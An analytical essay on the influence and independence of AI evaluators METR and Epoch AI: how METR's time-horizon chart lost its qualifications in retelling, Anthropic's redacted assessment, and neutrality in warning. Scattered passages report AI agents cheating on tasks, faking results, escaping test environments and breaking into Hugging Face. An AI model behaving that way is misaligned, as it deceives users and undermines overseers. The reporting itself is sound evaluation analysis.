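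Anson Ho of Epoch was in the Safety Report's writing group, and his colleagues Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain were among its informal reviewers, so the report isn't independent confirmation of Epoch's work. Because the report makes no specific policy recommendations, its use of METR's and Epoch's figures shows that the figures reached governments, but not that any government acted on them.

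The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also uses the time tasks take people as a scale for AI capability. It prepared four scenarios for 2030 together with the Safety Report. In one, progress stalls, and AI can do a range of tasks that take people hours, but only with heavy human support. In another, progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that might take people a month. The stalled-progress scenario cites METR's paper. The continued-progress scenario covers far more than software, so it needs evidence beyond METR's chart.

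The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) goes beyond quoting METR by estimating time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's latest doubling times as close to METR's. For models before Claude Mythos, the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Like METR, AISI has difficulty with long tasks, since it has only a few human baselines for its six longest.

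According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR also released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for use by others, including at least one government unit. Evaluators have therefore affected how governments test AI, which is better evidence of influence than a citation. This does not show whether the test results change policy.

Epoch's count of large models has a more direct connection to law, because the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator using Epoch's list from mid-2025 to plan its work would have had to prepare for between 33 and 55 models above this threshold. The count can't have influenced the original threshold, though, because the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

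### Forecasters

Forecasters depend on METR's figures more than anyone else. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. Its dates came partly from extending METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for an AI to replace the best programmers. The forecasters allowed for the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

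That possibility makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings would turn a one-hour horizon into 1,024 hours, or about six months of work. Under the formula, they would take 26 months, compared with 40 months if every doubling took four months. The formula's total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings one adds, so it predicts an infinite horizon by then. This prediction comes from the assumption that doubling times keep shrinking. METR's 2025 data fit steady exponential growth far better than a curve that becomes infinite.

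According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam writes that the more recent forecasts by the project's leaders still project a singularity fairly soon, and that influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take people years. The evidence of influence is good in this case, because METR's numbers go into the calculation and a different doubling time gives a different date.

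METR's January 2026 revision shows how quickly such a change can spread. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* presented it as tenfold growth a year and took this pace to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. Tenfold was a fair summary, since METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days correspond to about sevenfold and 17-fold growth a year. The post also expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had described the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and using the trend to date AGI also requires assuming that progress on METR's software tasks carries over to most other work.

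METR has other ties to the forecasters. The AI Futures Project's office is one floor above METR's, and METR reported in February 2026 that one of its own researchers had published a simplified version of the project's forecasting model. If METR's staff and the AI Futures Project forecast similar dates, they may be relying on much the same evidence and reasoning.

### Developers and investors

The boldest claims about the chart's influence come from an April 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express. According to the report, Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up. The report also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the line going up. The reporter thought it might be only a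 slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market.

The report doesn't name an investor who bought or sold because of METR's chart. It also describes chief executives radically changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, but gives no example. Such decisions may well have happened, but readers can't check whether the chart prompted them or was only used to justify them.

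Some of the spending certainly had other causes. Bengio and colleagues cite Meta's plan to spend $65 billion and OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion as examples of large investments. Both companies announced their plans in January 2025, two months before METR published the chart, so the chart could only have helped to sustain that spending later.

There is better evidence that the chart has shaped what people in the industry pay attention to. In a 2025 letter quoted by Witkin, Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the New York Times that the time-horizon evaluations had been hugely influential and had reached well beyond Silicon Valley. Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, whose reaction to METR's November update appears in Newsroom America, were both in the Safety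 Report's writing group, so some of the experts who judge METR's influence in the press also bring its figures to governments.

### How the chart loses its qualifications

Each retelling of METR's forecast for month-long tasks left out a little more. Second Thoughts describes how readers understood the forecast in 2025, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) is a short online digest.

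| Version | Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Results in METR's paper | A 50% success rate on month-long tasks like METR's by about 2030 | |
| The paper's own summary | If the results generalize to real software tasks, AI will be able to automate many that take a month within five years | The 50% success rate |
| Many readers in 2025 | AI that can replace most workers, or most remote ones, within five years | Also the "if" and the restriction to software |
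| Digest of April 2026 | AI will handle month-long expert tasks by 2027–2031 | The success rate, the "if" and the word "many" |

The success rate first went missing in the paper itself, whose most quotable sentence omits it. The digest also claims that the latest models solve eight-hour expert tasks in under two hours. This confuses the time a person needs with the time the AI takes, which METR's chart doesn't show.

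Marcus and Davis put much of the blame on METR. They praise the technical paper for its careful warnings but complain that METR's blog and tweets dropped them, and that others on social media went further. This is too hard on the announcement, which acknowledged that it was unclear what the results meant for the real world. But they give a striking example from social media, where somebody extrapolated from the chart that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take over an hour. METR had tested only fairly clean tasks, mostly in software.

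The chart's design makes some mistakes more likely. To see the width of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, Lee had to go to METR's page and hover over the dot. People on social media mostly share screenshots, where readers can't do this. Lee thinks this one result contributed a lot to the impression of faster progress, since it was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released only two months earlier. The interval was so wide that he couldn't tell whether the acceleration was real.

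After METR added a data point for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that alarmed posts about it didn't mention that it reflected a 50% success rate and covered only software.

Journalists have done better, though not perfectly. The Indian Express article explains that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely a takeover is, and it quotes Witkin's harshest criticism. But it also says the chart shows the length of task that AI can complete "reliably", when the chart is based on a 50% success rate. Before explaining the method, it tells readers that they really want to know how long agents can work before getting stuck. This invites readers to confuse how long a task takes a human with how long the AI runs, which is a mistake METR tries to correct.

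In February 2026, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) addressed these confusions in MIT Technology Review and reported how uncertain METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that "people are reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson used that remark as the starting point for his own list of myths about the graph.

Even Huckins' article was summarized inaccurately. One AI-written summary calls METR an MIT research group. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a digest with the same title as the article, says that nobody reads the footnotes. It also describes METR's line graph of time horizons as a bar chart of hacking and self-replication tasks.

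News coverage drops qualifications from official sources in much the same way. The Safety Report projected that, if the trend continues, AI will be able to complete certain software tasks lasting several hours by 2027, with an 80% success rate. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* left out the success rate but kept the other qualifications. Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's coverage, added that AI would become a real threat to jobs in this scenario, but followed this with the Safety Report's warning that reliable automation of long tasks isn't yet possible.

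By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had warned in the title of METR's update that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal's headline about the new results was *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Newsroom America's summary gave the doubling time on the original chart as four months instead of seven, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like almost no change.

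These examples come from critics, journalists and METR's staff, who have reason to notice and remember mistakes. The examples show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. Researchers could find out with a simple survey, showing readers the chart and asking whether an eight-hour horizon means that the AI works for eight hours, that it can do any eight-hour job, or that it completes about half of a certain set of eight-hour tasks.

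### The slowdown and the opposite camp

According to The Indian Express, AI sceptics took METR's 2025 productivity trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. The finding in METR's summary was narrower. METR wrote that "AI makes them slower" about experienced open-source programmers using early-2025 tools on their own projects.

Readers who looked at the details often picked the explanation they already favored. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the trial by Becker and colleagues, first thought it mainly showed how long it takes to learn to work with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with similar or less experience with their tools. He added that more practice with AI might make people worse at working without it, which would increase the measured benefit of AI even if the AI were no better. Rush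 warned against settling on a single factor. Willison agreed but said he couldn't resist choosing one, the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues used the result more cautiously, citing it alongside studies that had found gains, as one reason to call the evidence on AI's benefits inconclusive. They kept the description of the programmers as "experienced" but left out that there were only 16 of them, all working on projects they knew well.

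The correction in METR's February 2026 follow-up spread more slowly than the original result. Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says the original study was "all over the place". It describes the study as finding that people who used AI were 20% slower than those who didn't, though the trial actually compared the same people's tasks with and without AI. The blogger had only just discovered the follow-up, some time after its publication. He quotes METR's warning that its evidence was weak, but still concludes that the gain from AI now seems pretty significant.

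The Indian Express article reported that METR now estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That was close to METR's figure for the ten returning programmers only, which METR didn't trust. Sceptics had been too confident about the slowdown, and the follow-up could make optimists too confident about a speed-up.

Some optimists cited METR's time-horizon chart as evidence that AGI was close, while people worried about AI safety cited it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. Within four months, METR had also given skeptics evidence of hype, based partly on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results are compatible, because an agent can pass an automatic test on an unfamiliar one-hour task and still slow down an expert whose project has strict reviewers. Both camps could have corrected their own readings by considering the result the other side preferred.

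The slowdown METR found doesn't seem to have discouraged many programmers from using AI. In its next trial, METR had trouble finding people who would do half their work without it.

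## Does publishing on their own make evaluators independent of the developers?

An evaluator is independent, in the sense that matters most to readers, if it can publish findings that a developer dislikes. METR's and Epoch AI's own research might give them this freedom, by the following argument:

1. Public work needs no developer's permission.
2. Good public work earns an evaluator a reputation.
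3. The evaluator keeps that reputation if a developer withdraws its access.
4. It can therefore afford to displease a developer.

Even if the first three steps are right, the last doesn't quite follow, because how much losing access would hurt an evaluator depends on what it wants to learn. METR wants to know whether humanity could lose control of AI. If the most important models for that question run only inside the companies, losing access would greatly hurt METR's work, however famous its chart is.

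### Working without permission

Developers cannot stop much of this research. METR needed only willing programmers for its productivity trials, and Epoch can study a data center from satellite images. Measuring time horizons does require the developer's model, but METR's rule is to publish once a model is public, so a developer can prevent publication only by not releasing the model.

Outsiders still need an account to run a closed model, and the company sets the terms of use. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for legal and technical protection for people who study their products. The researchers feared bans or lawsuits if they tested a model's safety without explicit permission, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, which relays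 a Washington Post report. Measuring how well a model writes code is less likely to break a company's rules than trying to make it misbehave, so the risk is probably smaller for METR's chart than for other safety research.

Some public work depends on what developers choose to disclose. Kwa (2026) could estimate how much coding agents help Anthropic's researchers only because Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in its merged code. Others at METR disagree with his note, and only Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics. Kwa didn't need Anthropic's approval to publish the note, but Anthropic could stop publishing such numbers, as OpenAI could stop publishing its agents' success rates.

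Free credits also tie evaluators to developers. METR uses the access and credits it gets from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could probably pay for its present studies itself. In its work on the NanoGPT speedrun, one attempt by each of six models, with a limit of $10,000 per attempt, cost at most $60,000. The $71 million that METR reportedly raised in six months of 2026 would pay for more than a thousand such studies. But longer tasks will cost more, and smaller evaluators don't have that much money.

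Early access matters less, since it usually lets an evaluator publish a time horizon only a week or two sooner. A developer could still grant it as a favor, because it lets the evaluator publish on release day, when journalists are paying attention.

### Earning a reputation

METR is well known because of its chart. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) begins by remarking that the whole tech world sometimes seems to be waiting for the chart's next update. But METR has also evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. METR's reputation comes from both kinds of work, and it's hard to say how much of that reputation it would have if it had tested only public models.

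A single badly disclosed contract can undo much of the trust an evaluator has earned through public work. Epoch's contract with OpenAI covered only one benchmark, FrontierMath, but it affected trust in Epoch's other work too. Anyone who learned how little Epoch had told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding had reason to wonder what it might have left out elsewhere, even in work that no developer had paid for. Open data gave Epoch some protection, since anyone can redo a training compute estimate regardless of who funded FrontierMath. But most of FrontierMath's problems are secret, so readers had to take Epoch's word for the scores just when they had reason to doubt it.

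### Losing access

The best evidence on whether METR loses access when it criticizes a developer comes from May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and supported its criticism with its own earlier public research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access.

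This is encouraging, but it's a single case. METR also needed Anthropic's cooperation to write the review. In an updated version, METR notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared with METR for other projects.

If Anthropic had cut METR off, METR's chart would still be online and people would still trust it, but it would cover a less important part of the field. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. METR's chart can't include them. thezvi argues that anyone looking only at public models could think Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

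Access also restricts what METR's staff can tell one another. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, which covers non-public access, relationships with developers and funding. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The policy protects the developers' secrets, but a METR researcher writing about public trends might not know that a colleague has seen data that contradicts those trends, and the colleague couldn't mention it.

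### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest assessment of a single developer, Anthropic, depended on the developer's cooperation far more than its public research does. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free credits, which METR mostly used to analyze the data. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics, but METR got most of what it asked for.

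METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic's earlier figure, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

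| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently, as Rodriguez reports. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Anthropic's index used to rise by ten points a year and then rose by 19. If five of those points were a one-off jump, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate, which is the ratio Ord arrives at. The distinction matters for forecasts because the jump won't repeat every year unless the company keeps making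 such large increases in the size of its training runs.

The 1.4 in the table has a different origin, and METR suggests two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he came away convinced. METR also concedes that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case some of the doubling would be a return to normal.

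METR attributes 80% of the increase in speed to AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, removing AI's share of the increase would leave Anthropic improving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Rodriguez, factors such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted.

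The timing fits, since Claude became able to write code for hours on its own at about the time the scores began to rise faster, but it can't separate AI's contribution from anything else that changed that autumn. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Making individual staff faster also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made half the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

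### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

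Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, as METR admits. Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret. In the opening of its report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions substantial uncertainty and disagreement within the team. The estimate of a doubling is the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the project.

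Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But the safety and commercial reasons both support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a particular case. thezvi supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let somebody other than METR read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

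The redactions also make the result harder to debate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but it means critics could refute every argument they can see and still not refute the conclusion.

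Many people took METR's word anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, said the report had changed his view substantially and that he had been seriously wrong. An unknown consultancy publishing the same conclusion with the same gaps would probably have persuaded fewer people. METR's reputation mattered most here, and METR also put it at risk, because it will take much of the blame if the hidden evidence turns out to have been weak.

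In METR's earlier work with developers, the redactions had mattered much less. METR judged that those in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report were justified on balance. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including details of its checklist for OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of this affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later Anthropic assessment went deeper into how a company improves its models, which is what a company most wants to hide. If this pattern continues, better access will make METR's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

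### Did METR displease Anthropic?

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

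Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and had promised stronger security and monitoring by then. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

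METR published these findings, which were awkward for Anthropic, but the headline result was less so. Anthropic's chief executive had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The assessment is good evidence that METR will correct a developer's public statements, but it doesn't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a product launch or a share price.

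### Did its reputation win METR the access?

The public record doesn't settle this. McCandlish dates the start of the process to earlier in 2026, when Anthropic expected its progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them report conclusions. Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise in testing advanced models and no equity in the company. The update mentions several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR had carried out over the past year, but doesn't give METR's chart as a reason.

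METR's reputation probably helped. An outside verdict is of little use to Anthropic unless people trust the evaluator, and many of them know METR from its public research. METR's staff had also learned from that research how to interpret capability trends and surveys of AI's effect on productivity. But the earlier reviews may have mattered more, because they let Anthropic see whether METR could keep secrets. Anthropic's choice of other evaluators fits either explanation. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a large consultancy, neither of which has a chart as well known as METR's. METR has the deepest access, but it has also worked with Anthropic on more of these reports.

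A good reputation could also help an evaluator get better terms from developers. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted a lot of influence over what outside reviewers published, and Anthropic then became more open. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR's reputation may have helped it get these terms, but so may the summer's hacking incidents and the White House accord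 on outside auditors, which had put every developer under pressure to accept outside scrutiny.

The argument for independence is much stronger for METR's survival than for its access, because Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access. Experts quoted by Reuters worried about this, since a developer that chooses its own reviewers can also choose not to invite one back. If that happened, donations and public research would keep METR operating but wouldn't restore its access, and Anthropic could truthfully say that it still had independent evaluators.

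### What each kind of work can establish

| | Public research | Assessment with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of released models | Can measure it | Can measure it |
| Progress of unreleased models | Can't measure it | Can measure it |
| Causes of a developer's acceleration | Can suggest causes from timing and published figures | Can weigh causes using internal data, with much uncertainty |
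| Gaps between a developer's public and private claims | Can't find them | Can find them |
| Checks by outsiders | Often possible | Limited by redactions |
| Repeating the study | Needs no invitation once a model is public | Needs the developer's consent |

Public methods and internal data are more useful together. Epoch AI had found signs of acceleration from public capability measures in April 2026, and Anthropic's internal index is a version of Epoch's. The public methods let METR rely less on Anthropic's own ways of measuring progress, while the internal data let it test whether more training compute explained the change at Anthropic. Even together, they don't measure messier work well, because both indexes emphasize tasks that are easy to check.

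Public data can also help outsiders judge how far to trust a redacted report. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can test them on public benchmarks and see whether they lie on the line that METR described. This would check the speed of progress, though not the 80% that METR attributes to AI.

The public soon got an answer from a different source about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's latest filing for its stock market listing said it had now crossed it, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. METR's review may have prompted this statement, but a company selling shares also has a legal duty not to mislead investors. That duty doesn't depend on an evaluator's reputation or on whether the company has invited one in.

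## Should an organization that measures AI also warn about it?

Some of METR's staff have seen evidence about AI companies that the public hasn't, and METR's chief executive thinks those companies are probably on track to build AI that could cause human extinction. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, so it would not take an official position on what to do about such a danger. METR does recommend some safety measures, and its staff speak publicly about how likely they think various dangers are.

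### What the two organizations say about themselves

According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organization doesn't lobby, and its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. It accepts projects that might speed AI up as well as projects that might slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It will also point out a policy's consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect and add that keeping the number small would require a higher threshold, but it wouldn't recommend raising it. Its staff can still give their own opinions.

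Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, believes that people will make better decisions on average if they know more about AI. Epoch's neutrality does good only if he is right. If developers made better use of Epoch's research than governments did, the research might mainly help developers build more capable AI.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in one of the outcomes it measures.

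METR describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Ajeya Cotra told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that METR chooses the questions about AI and its risks whose answers would be most valuable for the world to know, "and then the answers are what they are". Her colleagues stressed that they weren't rooting for any particular outcome. When asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, would start in 2026, they gave answers from under 1% to around 10%.

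In May 2026, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, went much further, in a statement reproduced by Haggstrom (2026), in *The situation we are in*. She made four claims:

- Developers are likely on track to build AI capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, quite possibly within a few years.
- The work is chaotic and rushed. Models regularly violate their users' intent, and security probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models.
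- METR and other independent groups have far too few resources to keep up.
- A "reasonable" civilization would be going much more slowly, because getting the benefits of advanced AI a little sooner isn't worth the risk.

Barnes marked the last claim as her opinion. But she runs METR, and many readers will assume that she speaks for it.

### What METR said about slowing down in autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, while METR was examining Anthropic. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra would address senators four days later, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known people warning about AI. An audience might well associate her with their views, whatever she said.

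On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing about AI agents that act beyond human control. The hearing followed an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter warned that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them in detail. Painter asked companies and the government to disclose more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Krishnan doesn't mention Painter calling for a slowdown.

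Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was more outspoken at the same hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other towards superintelligence and gave about a 50% chance that they would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely.

METR recommends action, mostly on safety practices. After the Hugging Face incident, it urged companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results. METR's *Updates* also lists comments since 2023 on proposed US rules and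 guidance. No title listed there up to 5 November 2026 includes a call for slower development, though the documents themselves may.

Anthropic's plans for slowing down include a role for outside evaluators. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish describes embedded evaluators as part of the company's commitment to "pacing the frontier", though he says that METR's assessment of Anthropic was separate from this. The table of contents in thezvi's Thanksgiving newsletter introduces the section on pacing with the words "METR is here to help". This suggests that METR was offering practical help, but one line is thin evidence. An evaluator can help check whether a company keeps its promises without taking a view on how fast AI should advance.

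### Four kinds of neutrality

Arguments about whether an evaluator is neutral often run together four different things.

| Neutrality in | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Takes no side on AI progress, but has "an opinionated view" of which questions matter | Chooses questions for their bearing on risk |
| Method | Publishes many of its data and formulas | Publishes code and results, but keeps most tasks secret |
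| Reporting results | Promises not to tailor the data to a narrative | Tries to prevent misreadings without distorting results |
| Recommending action | Makes no official policy recommendations | Recommends disclosure, monitoring and investigations |

An evaluator can care about the outcome and still measure accurately, just as a doctor who studies cancer because her mother died of it can still count tumors honestly. But the choice of questions affects what the public learns. If evaluators published 100 accurate studies of what AI might do wrong and none of what it had improved, readers would get a lopsided picture.

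Neutrality in method is harder than it sounds. In his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. He argued that this threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

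A simple calculation shows how this applies to warnings. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the cost of failing to warn about a real danger, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If a warning would prevent the harm, warning has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to warn when the probability of danger is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. METR's researchers gave probabilities for an intelligence explosion that span almost exactly this range. Two of them could therefore agree on the probability but disagree about whether to warn, because they differ on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

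Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report the probability and let other people weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply. Jeffrey's advice is good for a forecast, but scientists still make a value judgment when they decide that the probability is sound enough to report.

METR had to make such a choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was far longer if METR counted cheating as success rather than failure. Someone mainly worried about missing a dangerous model might prefer the higher figure, while someone worried about a false alarm might prefer the lower one. METR published both and called neither robust, which is close to what Jeffrey recommended. But it still needs a standard rule for its chart, and it chose to count cheating as failure.

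Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumors. Calling the doubtful cases tumors makes regulators less likely to miss a danger but more likely to regulate unnecessarily. METR's reviewers face similar choices when they decide whether a model has cheated.

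In her later work, Douglas argues that it is legitimate to use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to use them in place of evidence. By her standard, METR could report a possible danger on weaker evidence than it would want for a possible benefit, ideally saying that it was doing so, but it couldn't raise an estimate to get more attention.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), which is more useful for recommendations, describes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and an honest broker sets out the range of choices and what each would involve. Epoch mostly acts as an arbiter. At the Senate hearing, Painter acted as an arbiter when he described what agents can do and as an advocate when he asked for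 more disclosure. An honest broker would have compared disclosure with strict liability, a slower pace and doing nothing.

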